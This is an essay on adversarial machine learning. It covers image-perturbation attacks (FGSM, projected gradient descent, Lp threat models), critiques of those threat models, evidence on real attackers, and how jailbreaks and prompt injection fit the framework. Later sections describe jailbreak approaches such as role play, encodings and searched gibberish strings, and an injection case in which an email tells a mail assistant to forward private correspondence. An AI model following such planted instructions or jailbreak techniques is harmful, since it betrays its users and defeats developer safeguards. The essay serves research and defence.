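# Whether research on small image perturbations was the right model for later attacks on AI systems

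## Small image perturbations and jailbreaks: the basic ideas

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine learning model err. The idea is older than modern neural networks. Researchers were already fooling the simple classifiers inside spam filters in 2004, according to Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. From 2013 on, researchers published thousands of papers on the subject, a large share of them about fooling image classifiers with changes too small for a person to notice. Chatbots built on language models arrived about a decade later, and users found jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks have no size limit, and people often write them in plain prose. Researchers disagree about whether the work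 on small image changes was good preparation for jailbreaks, and the disagreement depends on what the attacker is allowed to do in each case.

An image classifier takes in the numbers that make up a picture and gives a probability for each label on a fixed list. Its answer is the most probable label. In 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could change a network's answer for a correctly labelled photograph by computing a faint pattern and adding it to the picture. The altered picture looked the same to a person. In one set of examples, the network labelled every altered photograph "ostrich", whatever it showed. Random noise had far less effect, so the specific pattern mattered. The altered pictures also often fooled other networks, including ones with a different design or different training data.

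Classifiers often make mistakes, but people were surprised that an attacker could cause one on demand, starting from a picture the network classified correctly.

### Measuring a small change

To study such changes, researchers needed a number for "small". They took it from a family of measures called Lp norms. Write the change as a list of numbers d, one for each value in the image. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three norms in common use:

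- L0 counts the pixels that differ at all, however large the difference.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: square every entry of d, add up the squares and take the square root.
- L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest single entry of d, ignoring its sign. A limit on it caps how far each value may move but lets all of them move at once.

A norm-bounded perturbation is a change whose size, by one of these measures, stays below a fixed limit, usually written ε (epsilon). The most familiar limit is 8/255 in L∞. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, provides a simple example. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value per pixel, for a total of 3,072 values. Software stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. A limit of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker move every value up or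 down by as much as 8 levels, about 3% of the full range. Each value then has up to 17 possible settings, and the number of permitted pictures around a single photograph has about 3,780 digits.

A change that is small under one norm can be large under another. Moving all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 gives an L2 size of about 1.74, and turning a single pixel from black to white gives almost the same, 1.73. But the first change alters all 1,024 pixels and has an L∞ size of only 0.03, while the second alters one pixel and has the maximum L∞ size, 1. Carlini and Wagner declined to say which norm is best and noted that none matches human perception perfectly.

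*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed a principled starting point for limiting the size of a perturbation. An 8-bit image discards anything finer than 1/255 of the pixel range, so a sensible classifier should not react when every value changes by less than that. The usual limit of 8/255 is eight times larger, so it rests instead on the looser judgement that the picture still shows the same thing. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which nearly every pixel is either ink or blank, the paper allowed changes of 0.25 of the range, because people can still read the digits.

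### Searching for the worst permitted change

With a norm and a limit fixed, the attack becomes a problem in optimisation. Let x be the image, y its correct label and L the loss, the quantity that training drives down. A common choice of L is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label, so that it is near zero when the model is confidently right and large when the model is confidently wrong. The attacker holds the model fixed and looks for the change that does the most damage:

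maximise L(x + d, y) over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε

This is an untargeted attack because any wrong label will do, whereas a targeted attack aims for a particular one. Szegedy and colleagues had posed the problem the other way round, asking for the smallest change, measured by L2 norm, that produces a chosen wrong label. They used a slow method, minimising a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss on the chosen label, and adjusting the weight until they found the smallest change that still produced that label.

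Goodfellow and colleagues found a much cheaper route, the fast gradient sign method. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is a list of 3,072 numbers, each of which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if one value rose slightly. Training a network already requires gradients with respect to its weights, and the same machinery delivers these. The method keeps only their signs and moves every value by the full allowance in the direction that raises the loss:

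d = ε · sign(gradient of L with respect to x)

In a toy example, a classifier chooses between labels A and B for an "image" of four grey pixels, x = (0.6, 0.3, 0.4, 0.8). It multiplies the pixels by the weights (3, −2, 4, −1), adds up the results and subtracts 1.5. A positive score means A. The score is 1.8 − 0.6 + 1.6 − 0.8 − 1.5 = 0.5. The logistic function, the standard way to turn a score into a probability, converts this to a 62% probability for A. If A is the correct label, the loss is 0.47.

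For this model, the gradient of the loss is the list of weights multiplied by −0.38, the negative of the probability the model gives to B, which comes to (−1.13, 0.76, −1.51, 0.38). The attack uses only the signs of these numbers, so it lowers the first and third pixels and raises the second and fourth. With ε = 0.1, the attacked image is (0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.9), and its score is 1.5 − 0.8 + 1.2 − 0.9 − 1.5 = −0.5. The probability of A drops to 38%, the loss rises to 0.97, and the model now answers B, although no pixel changed by more than a tenth of the range.

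The score fell by exactly 1.0, which is ε times the sum of the weights with their signs ignored. No other change within the limit can lower it further. Of the sixteen ways to move all four pixels up or down by 0.1, only three flip the answer, and the average effect on the score is zero. This is why random noise is a poor attack. The attack is also stronger on larger images. At a limit of 8/255, changing four pixels can shift the score by about 0.13 times the average weight, while changing 3,072 values can shift it by about 96 times the average weight. Researchers dispute whether this arithmetic also explains the weakness of deep networks, but the attack works well on simple models. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a classifier of the same logistic type to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary test images and 99% of images attacked with ε at 0.25.

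In the toy model one step is enough, because the gradient points the same way everywhere. In a deep network the gradient changes as the input changes, so one large step can overshoot. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made projected gradient descent the standard attack. This method takes several small steps and recomputes the gradient before each one. After each step, it "projects" any value more than ε from the original back to the edge of the permitted range. In the four-pixel case with steps of 0.04, the first pixel would go from 0.6 to 0.56, 0.52 and then 0.48, and the projection would return it to 0.5.

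For training on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of 2 levels each, starting at a random point and staying within a total limit of 8 levels throughout. One network they trained to withstand such attacks labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step method and further, to 45.8%, under 20 steps of projected gradient descent. The last two figures measure robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right under a specified attack.

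This search might miss a worse change elsewhere inside the limit. To check, Mądry and colleagues took five test images from each of two collections and restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each image. The searches ended at many different places, but the losses there were nearly equal, with no extreme outliers. They concluded that an attacker who relies on gradients would probably not do much better, though they acknowledged that their evidence fell short of proof.

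### What the attacker knows and may do

All of this assumes that the attacker has the model's weights, which are needed to compute gradients. Security researchers call this white-box access. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Vassilev and colleagues describe black-box attacks as more practical and justify white-box tests as a check against the worst case. They also describe grey-box attacks, where the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its weights.

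Access is one part of a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) also consider whether the attacker chooses the starting input or receives it. Under the standard rules for image attacks, the attacker receives a picture drawn at random from the test set, wants any wrong label, knows everything about the model and may add any change within ε. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that real attackers work under these rules, but the rules are complete, so laboratories that follow them can compare results.

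Attackers with only black-box access to a classifier can still fool it. Some estimate the gradient from the model's answers, and the better methods need fewer than a thousand queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Others rely on transfer, which means that an attack made for one model can also work on another. They train a substitute model, attack it with full white-box access and send the results to the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes how to build the substitute by querying the target for labels on carefully chosen inputs, and the two models need not be of the same type.

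*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the report on a contest between attackers and defenders, puts the share of adversarial examples that transfer between models anywhere from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the data. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) points out that an attacker who trains a substitute model on separate data is partly relying on luck, while one who trains it to mimic the target can raise the odds with effort. Transferred attacks were weaker than direct ones against the hardened network of Mądry and colleagues. Seven steps of projected gradient descent computed on the network itself cut its accuracy to 50.0%. The same attack computed on an independently trained copy left it at 64.2%, and on a copy with ordinary training at 86.0%, barely below its score on clean images.

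### Language models, refusals and jailbreaks

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next. To produce a reply, software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it. Because tokens are discrete, an attacker cannot change one by a small amount such as 8/255 and must replace it with a different token, which can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

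In a chatbot, the user's message is only part of that sequence. The developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, usually come first, followed by the user's text and a marker that opens the assistant's reply. The model continues the sequence from that marker.

A language model trained only on text from the web will continue many prompts that its developer would rather it did not. Developers therefore train it further by showing it examples of good replies, including refusals, and by having people rate its replies, then adjusting its weights to make the preferred kind more likely. This refusal training changes the probabilities of different replies, so the model will now most likely decline a direct request for instructions to build a bomb. But the training does not necessarily erase what the model learned earlier, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers can try to recover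 the suppressed abilities.

A jailbreak tries to make a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse, using only the prompt. The user might ask the model to play a character who has no rules, or write the request in an encoding that the model can decode but that its refusal training did not cover. A jailbreak that works through the meaning of readable text, such as role play or persuasion, is called a semantic jailbreak. Other jailbreaks consist of near-gibberish strings found by a computer search. All of these are adversarial examples under the broad definition, which covers any input designed to cause a mistake, but they are not norm-bounded perturbations.

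Prompt injection is a different attack from jailbreaking, though the terms are often confused. Willison (2024), a software developer and blogger, complained of people who say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in a prompt injection, as the term is used here, a third party plants instructions in material that the model will read on the user's behalf, such as a web page or an email, and the user is typically the victim. For example, an assistant that sorts someone's mail might read a message telling it to forward private correspondence to a stranger, and do so. (Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, because they also apply the term "prompt injection" to users who override a developer's instructions.) The attack is possible because the model receives instructions and data in the same sequence of tokens. Labels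 that mark who wrote each part only partly solve this. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, whose 2026 work on "role confusion" Willison summarised, found that models do not reliably tell privileged text from untrusted text.

### Why one game has a size limit and the other does not

In the image game the right answer depends on the starting image. Swapping a photograph of a cat for one of a dog changes the classifier's output, but as Rando, Zhang and colleagues observe in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2026), that is not an interesting attack. The classifier is supposed to change its answer. An attack counts only if the correct label has stayed put while the model's label moved, and someone has to guarantee that it stayed put. Asking a person to check every attacked picture would be slow, and impossible inside an automated search. The size limit does the job instead: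 if no value has moved by more than 8/255, the cat is presumably still a cat. Written out, the demand on the classifier is

for every d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε, the model's label for x + d is the correct label of x.

Without the limit, the demand would be absurd, because d could be the difference between the cat picture and the dog picture, and only a broken classifier would still answer "cat". A limit can also be too loose. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who may change each value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey, which no classifier could label correctly.

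Now write out the demand that a jailbreak violates:

for every input x, the model's reply to x is not among the forbidden outputs.

The definition of a jailbreak doesn't include a starting input or a correct answer that a change might spoil. Working instructions for a nerve agent are equally harmful whether the prompt was a polite question, ten pages of role play or a string of gibberish. Limiting the distance from some original prompt would rule out most of those attacks without making the outputs any less harmful. Rando and colleagues write that the safety property depends on the input for images but not for jailbreaks, so there is no obvious meaningful bound on the attacker.

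The contrast is a little less clear in practice. "Forbidden" has no formal definition, and what counts as harmful can depend on context. Some inputs also meet the definition without revealing any weakness, as when a user pastes in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it. Prompt injection fits neither definition neatly. The right behaviour does vary with the input, since whether forwarding an email is a failure depends on what the user asked for. But the planted text has no harmless original from which a norm could measure its distance. For image classifiers, ε gave researchers a common measure of how much an attacker could change an image, so two defences tested at 8/255 on the same images had faced attackers with the same freedom. Rando and colleagues find no equivalent for jailbreaks, where researchers almost always let the attacker submit any text.

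## The case that small perturbations were the wrong threat model

The limit on perturbation size made results comparable between laboratories. In July 2018 Gilmer and colleagues argued that it also meant most of those results had little bearing on security. The criticism came from inside the field. Four of the five authors worked at Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, and one of them, Ian Goodfellow, had helped invent the fast gradient sign method.

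They criticised papers that proposed defences against small perturbations and presented them as security work. They counted well over fifty that followed essentially the standard rules for image attacks. These papers seldom mentioned a real system that someone might attack, and the group knew of none that used the rules to secure a real system. The group exempted work that studied small perturbations for other reasons, such as understanding how networks generalise, and the older research on spam and malware, which had started from real attackers.

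The argument is that a defender who assumes perturbations will stay within a size limit, ε, is relying on attackers to respect it. If attackers have no reason to, they will exceed it, and the defence's accuracy within the limit will be little evidence of how well it works against them.

### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by whether they choose the input they start from, and by what must still be true of the input when they have finished with it. That gave five "action spaces":

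- Indistinguishable perturbation: the attacker receives an input at random and may change it only in ways that no person could detect.
- Content-preserving perturbation: the attacker again receives the input, but may change it as visibly as they like if the content survives. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that recognises the broadcast. They can crop the picture or film a television screen, and the viewers won't mind, because they are watching for free.
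- Non-suspicious input: the attacker may make any input from scratch, provided it looks genuine to a person. Suppose several people are banned from a site and want to get any one of them past its face-recognition cameras while guards look out for odd behaviour. Any disguise will do if it passes for a real, uncovered face.
- Content-constrained input: the attacker may submit anything that carries a particular payload. A spam email must deliver its advertisement, and a piece of malware must still run.
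- Unconstrained input: the attacker may submit anything at all. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face can show it whatever works.

Pirated streams, spam and malware were already everyday problems in 2018, and hackers had reported fooling the iPhone's face recognition. The example of the banned group was hypothetical. The first category, in which the attacker needs an undetectable change, is the closest to the standard rules. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a product, service or system that fit it and found no compelling case. Subtlety often helps an attacker by providing deniability or letting the attack run longer before anyone notices. But an attacker whose subtle attempt fails can try a more obvious one or start from a different input.

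### Why attackers would choose something easier

Defence papers sometimes described attack scenarios, most commonly one in which an attacker slightly alters a stop sign, a self-driving car fails to recognise it, and the car crashes. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that the same attacker could put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it down. Knocking it down works against every classifier, from every angle and in any light, and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over, so a car has to cope with missing ones anyway. A classifier that resists faint patterns but misreads more ordinary signs might well be the worse choice for the car.

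Malware doesn't fit the standard rules either. At least two defence papers assumed that an attacker takes a random malicious program and changes only a few of the features the detector extracts from it. Real malware authors write the whole program, and can encrypt the harmful part and randomise the routine that decrypts it. They care about the detector's features only when doing so helps them.

For face recognition, the scenario came from researchers who had made patterned glasses that cause a system to mistake the wearer for someone else. If a guard stands at the checkpoint, the intruder has to fool the guard too, and a good prosthetic mask can fool both the guard and the system. An intruder at an unguarded checkpoint has no need to be subtle. Gilmer and colleagues made the same argument about licence plates. A driver could compute a pattern that makes a traffic camera misread the plate,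 but a person would then look at the photograph. A clear spray that overexposes the plate makes it unreadable to that person as well.

These arguments hold only while attackers have an easier option than small perturbations. Five people looked for a realistic example and found none, but one may still exist, and the group said that researchers should study such a case on its own terms if it turned up. It still seems right to put the burden of proof on people who present a defence as a security measure, who should be able to say which attacker it guards against.

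### The attack that changes nothing

Gilmer and colleagues proposed a simple check on any set of rules, which they called the test set attack. The attacker leaves the inputs alone and submits ordinary ones until the classifier gets one wrong. If the classifier errs on a share e of ordinary inputs, the chance of at least one error in n attempts is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

and the attacker needs 1/e attempts on average. Accuracy figures from Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, show what this means for a defence. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network was right on 92.6% of unaltered images, and a similar network trained to resist L∞ perturbations was right on 80.2%. The attacker therefore needs about 14 attempts against the ordinary network and 5 against the defended one. With five attempts, the chance of success is 32% against the first and 67% against the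 second. Gilmer and colleagues cited eleven defence papers whose methods raised ordinary error in this way.

The attack works only for an attacker who will accept any mistake on any input. The standard rules describe such an attacker, but a blackmailer who wants to get one particular photograph past a filter can't swap it for another. Goodfellow disagreed with this part of the paper in the paper itself, arguing that how easily an attacker can find and repeat an error matters more than the number of errors.

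Something close to the test set attack happened in public. "Not Hotdog" was a popular phone app that judged whether a photo contained a hot dog, and users enjoyed posting its mistakes on Twitter. Gilmer and colleagues collected examples including a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. The people who found these presumably had no machine learning expertise and no access to the model.

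### A strong defence outside its limit

The best defence then available for MNIST was a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand L∞ changes of up to 0.3. Other researchers had repeatedly failed to break it within that limit, which was unusual because published defences were often broken at the time. Gilmer and colleagues tested it against an attacker who only has to keep the digit legible. This attacker represented someone trying to get an abusive picture of a recognisable person past a filter in order to post it.

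In the first test, they treated every pixel within two steps of a bright one (above 0.7) as part of the digit and let the attack set all the other pixels freely. The network's robust accuracy was 0%. In the second, they drew a straight line across the image at a random angle, and tried again if the network still answered correctly. This attack required no knowledge of the network's weights, design or training data, and the median number of queries before an error was 6.

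Gilmer and colleagues called the first result unsurprising, since nobody had designed the network for such changes. It is still telling because the changes are so large under every Lp norm that a limit ε wide enough to allow them would also allow pictures of other digits. Researchers therefore could not counter this attack by improving the defence within the standard rules and slowly raising ε.

Engstrom and colleagues had found much the same with gentler changes. They rotated each image by up to 30 degrees and shifted it by up to about 10% of its width, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and tried 775 combinations per image. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 2.8%. On MNIST, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 99.3% to 26.0%, and that of a network trained against L∞ attacks fell from 98.7% to 1.2%. Training against small perturbations had made the MNIST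 network more vulnerable, mainly because of shifts. The two MNIST networks did about equally well against rotation alone, but against shifts alone the ordinary one was 89.8% accurate and the L∞-trained one 34.1%.

Their comparison of search methods is just as damaging to the standard rules. A 200-step gradient search for a harmful rotation and shift cut the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 62.7%, while picking the worst of ten random tries cut it to 20.1%. For pixel changes, Mądry and colleagues had found that searches from many starting points all ended at about the same loss. With rotations and shifts, the loss has many low peaks, so a gradient search gets stuck on a nearby one.

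But Engstrom and colleagues recovered part of the lost accuracy by training networks on the worst of ten random transformations of each image, then taking a majority vote over several transformed copies at test time. Worst-case accuracy rose to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 98% on MNIST. Once they had identified the right threat, an approach much like the one used against small perturbations worked fairly well.

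### Distance and what people see

Even as a stand-in for "looks the same", ε has problems, which Gilmer and colleagues illustrated with a shift of one pixel. If a 32 by 32 picture is black on the left half and white on the right, a person would hardly notice everything moving one pixel to the right. But one column of 32 pixels has gone from white to black, so 96 colour values have changed by the full range. The change has an L∞ size of 1, the maximum, and an L2 size of 9.8. The usual L∞ limit of 8/255 permits changes with an L2 size of at most 1.74.

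Networks do fail on changes like this. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reports that applying the same one-pixel change to every image, without any search, fooled modern networks about 30% of the time. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) found that moving an image by one pixel still significantly altered how state-of-the-art models represented about 40% of test images.

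A change can look tiny and have a large norm. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) showed in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that a change with a small norm can also look large. They asked 399 people to label small images. One group saw the originals, a second saw images that software had altered to fool a network while looking unchanged, and a third saw images altered by a similar distance but designed to mislead people too.

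| Images and distance | Originals | Altered to look unchanged | Altered to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4–5% of pixels changed (L0) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 distance of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ distance of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages are the average share of answers that matched the original label. The 3% is low because a member of the team had edited those digits by hand until they resembled other digits. The participants were reading them correctly. A defender who trains a network to keep the original label for every change within the limit is therefore training it to mislabel some images.

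The result applies less strongly to the most familiar limit, 8/255. An L∞ distance of 0.1 is more than three times that, and Sharif and colleagues accepted that people might not be fooled at lower limits. L∞ can also track changes of label better than L2 does. *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a 2018 talk by Goodfellow, includes a handwritten 7 and a handwritten 9 that are only 3.21 apart in L2. Moving every pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.25 leaves it readable but gives an L2 distance of 7. The different digit is therefore closer in L2, whereas the altered digit is closer in L∞, at 0.25 compared with 0.996. A small L∞ limit is a reasonable way to make sure that a label still applies, but it doesn't cover everything that an attacker could do without anyone noticing.

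### Attacks with no size limit

Two other projects from Google dropped the limit altogether. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues made a printed sticker that causes a classifier to answer "toaster". They searched for the pattern that gave "toaster" the highest average log probability when software pasted it into many photographs at random positions, sizes and angles. In one test, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When the sticker lay beside the banana, the classifier answered "toaster" with 99% confidence. A same-sized picture of a real toaster worked far less well.

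Brown and colleagues argued that the patch's garish look often wouldn't matter, because many systems run with nobody checking each input, and a passer-by might take the patch for art. The attacker doesn't need to know the scene in advance, so one person could design a patch and others could print it. But the researchers made the patch by gradient-based search on models whose weights they had. It is therefore evidence against limiting attacks to small perturbations, but not against the search methods that researchers had developed under that limit. The patch had some effect on a phone app that they had not trained it for, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

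*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in response to this criticism. Defenders would submit a classifier that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers would see its code and weights and could submit any picture. An attack would succeed if every human judge agreed that the picture clearly showed one of the two objects and the classifier confidently gave the other. To stop classifiers from abstaining on everything, the rules required them to answer correctly on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures. The first defence to survive 90 days would win half of the prize money.

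Human judgement replaced ε in this contest. At least three people had to look at each submitted image, so the organisers planned to cap each team at ten attacks a day. They also wanted defenders to beat three fixed attacks in a warm-up before the real contest opened, which was demanding. Google's *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), the contest's project page, lists an early baseline from Google Brain that scored 98.8% on the easiest of the warm-up's five measures and 2.5% on the hardest.

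### What real attackers do

Gilmer and colleagues mostly reasoned about what an attacker would prefer. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for evidence of real attacks. Several of them worked at companies including Meta and Norton. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients.

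The researchers then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning detector looks for phishing pages, which imitate a trusted site to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify 9,000 pages and passed them to human experts. Most were unlike anything in the training data. Among 100 pages that the researchers examined closely, the tricks were crude and of kinds attackers have known for decades. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) gives some of the counts: 25 pages varied the style of the company's name, 16 left the name out, 11 stretched the logo and 6 disguised the words "log in".

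*Towards Web Phishing Detection Limitations and Mitigation* (2022), a larger study, supports the same conclusion. It examined 13,000 phishing pages and traced their success to methods such as hosting the page on a reputable service, copying the HTML structure of legitimate pages, and hiding the harmful content until the visitor clicks something.

Apruzzese and colleagues also questioned how researchers measure the effort an attack takes. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last to submit. The third-placed team used 608 queries and submitted first. Both teams relied on what they knew about phishing. If time matters more than queries, as it often would for a criminal, the third-placed team arguably had the better attack. Yet of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that appeared at four leading security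 conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in money, and none counted people's time.

Deployed systems make refined attacks even harder. Facebook's spam detection has four layers, not all of which use machine learning, and the first layers block bulk activity such as repeated probing. Verdicts are also delayed, and a spammer may not find out which layer caught the message, or even that a model was involved. The spammer therefore gets little of the feedback that a black-box search needs.

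The absence of gradient attacks among the pages the detector was uncertain about is limited evidence that phishers don't use them. A very good perturbation would have made the detector confidently pass the page, which would have kept it out of that group. Nor can anyone verify which trick a phisher had in mind. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged this, answering their own question about whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns detectors of network intrusions, repeats that no concrete evidence of such attacks exists, but it cites Apruzzese for the claim and so adds little support.

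*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases that others had presented as real-world attacks. Some were the work of academics with no malicious purpose, and others would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted.

The best reply to this case is that gradients may only help researchers find faster what attackers would find anyway. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used gradients to choose which parts of a file to alter, and conceded that a real adversary might not. It assumed that the adversary would run a similar search by trying random changes and keeping the best. This seems plausible for someone who patiently edits a file, but it doesn't cover the phisher who leaves out the company's name.

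### Where jailbreaks fall in the 2018 scheme

Gilmer and colleagues were writing about classifiers, but their categories fit language models fairly well. A person trying to jailbreak a chatbot in private has unconstrained input, like the phone thief. The prompt can be role play, code or gibberish, because nobody else has to find it natural. But it must still convey what the attacker wants, much as spam must carry its advertisement, and this pushes many jailbreaks towards content-constrained input. Jailbreaks resemble spam more closely when the developer adds a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs. None of these attackers needs to make an indistinguishable change to a random starting prompt.

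Gilmer and colleagues came closest to foreseeing prompt injection with their example of a non-suspicious attack, in which someone hides a command in a voicemail or television advertisement, and a voice assistant such as the Amazon Echo hears it and unlocks the house or buys something. The owner is the victim, and a third party supplies the input. The same attack with an email instead of a recording, and an assistant built on a language model instead of the Echo, is prompt injection as people now know it. Gilmer and colleagues also saw that the input needs to seem innocent only if someone is there to notice it.

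They were also right about who the attackers would be. The Not Hotdog users, who tried things for fun and posted what worked, look a lot like the first jailbreakers. The researchers were also right to advise looking beyond the model. They suggested that a site could ban a user after one prohibited upload, which would make it unrealistic to assume that attackers have endless queries, and that a voice assistant could notify its owner whenever it receives a command.

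Gilmer and colleagues' framework fits jailbreaks less well in how it defines success. They assumed that an attacker succeeds by causing a labelling error, and in most of their examples the classifier decides what to let through. A spammer, for instance, has already written the advertisement and only needs to get it past the filter. In a jailbreak, the model writes the harmful text, so the attacker gains nothing from getting past a refusal if the instructions that follow are useless. All five of the framework's categories describe inputs, and none measures how much harm an output does.

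The scheme also leaves open how attackers find their inputs. It sorts attackers by what they are free to submit, and one with complete freedom might still want a gradient to guide the search. The 2018 critics made a strong case that limiting perturbations to size ε modeled the wrong attacker, but that does not settle whether the methods researchers developed for that attacker would be useful against others.

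## The case for starting with a simple, measurable problem

Goodfellow did as much as anyone to establish the small-perturbation problem, but in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, published a month before the critique he co-wrote, he called it a toy game with no relevance to most practical purposes. He also called it the drosophila of the field, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is simple and breeds quickly. Defenders of this work argue that researchers can score classifiers on the problem easily and in the same way everywhere, and that a classifier that fails will probably also fail against attackers with more freedom.

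### A cheap way to label new pictures

The limit on perturbation size lets researchers score a model on attacked pictures without asking a person to label each one. Goodfellow and colleagues described this in 2014 as copying labels from nearby pictures. They compared training on attacked pictures to active learning, in which a person labels the examples that are hard for the model, except that here the labels are copied.

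Goodfellow wanted ε, the limit on how much a picture could be altered, to be as large as possible without changing the correct label, because a larger limit covers more pictures. He would have tested classifiers on every possible picture if anyone could have labelled them all. He called it a common misconception that the changes are supposed to be too small to notice.

Researchers can score a classifier on only a tiny fraction of possible pictures. At the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, the permitted pictures around all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs make up about one in 10³⁶¹⁴ of the pictures that the format allows. A good score on them is useful mainly as a sign of how the classifier behaves on other pictures. Goodfellow had hoped that something simple, perhaps a Bayesian neural network (one that represents uncertainty about its weights), would do well both near the labelled pictures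 and on pictures that are hard to score.

### Goodfellow's dissent

Gilmer and colleagues wanted classifiers to make fewer mistakes, both on ordinary images and across the space of possible inputs. Goodfellow replied, in a subsection under his own name, that the volume of that space a classifier gets wrong is mostly irrelevant. The fast gradient sign method produces one altered image for each original and limit on the size of the change. These images occupy no volume in the input space, yet most undefended models misclassify them, and anyone with the model's weights can compute them.

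He also thought that accuracy on ordinary test images was the wrong basis for choosing a model, because it assumes that no attacker will ever turn up. Robust accuracy has the opposite fault and assumes that every input is an attack. He suggested estimating the share p of inputs that will be attacks and choosing the model with the highest value of

(1 − p) × ordinary accuracy + p × robust accuracy

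For example, suppose that an undefended CIFAR-10 network is right on 95% of ordinary images and 0% of attacked ones. The hardened network of Mądry and colleagues was right on 87.3% and 45.8%, so it is the better choice only if attacks make up more than about 14% of inputs. For one defence on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the critique gives a break-even share of 7.1%. The true break-even share could be higher, because accuracy on attacked images is measured only against the attacks tried so far, and a better attack would lower it.

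In a footnote to the critique, Goodfellow defended work on small perturbations as basic research. He wrote that if such work reveals something fundamental about deep networks, it may later matter for security. This argument gives little support to papers that presented their defences as security measures.

### Reasons that don't need an attacker

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons to study defences. First, real attackers exist. Second, an attacker can reveal how badly a system might fail under unusual conditions. Third, people and machines can score about equally well on ordinary images but differ enormously under attack, so robustness measures a kind of progress that ordinary accuracy does not.

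To illustrate the second reason, they imagined a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, and a 95% chance would take about three billion tests. Someone deliberately looking for the failure may find it much sooner. If a capable attacker searches hard and finds nothing, that is good evidence that the system won't fail by accident.

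Carlini and colleagues conceded that the threat model of small perturbations was "highly limited". But they thought that a model that fails within the limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models. Robustness to small changes would then be necessary for real robustness, though not sufficient. The reasoning is simple. If an attacker may submit any altered version of a picture, the options include every version within ε, so

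accuracy against the freer attacker ≤ accuracy within ε

The hardened CIFAR-10 network's accuracy is therefore at most 45.8% against an attacker who knows its weights and can alter the same images without restriction. Its accuracy could be much lower, as the MNIST network's was when Gilmer and colleagues drew lines across the digits.

The inequality holds only if the less restricted attacker can make the small changes. Someone who uploads an image file controls every pixel, but someone who walks past a camera does not, and an attacker without the model's weights may not be able to work out which pixels to change. For these last two, a model's failure within ε is weaker evidence that an attack would succeed than the word "necessary" suggests.

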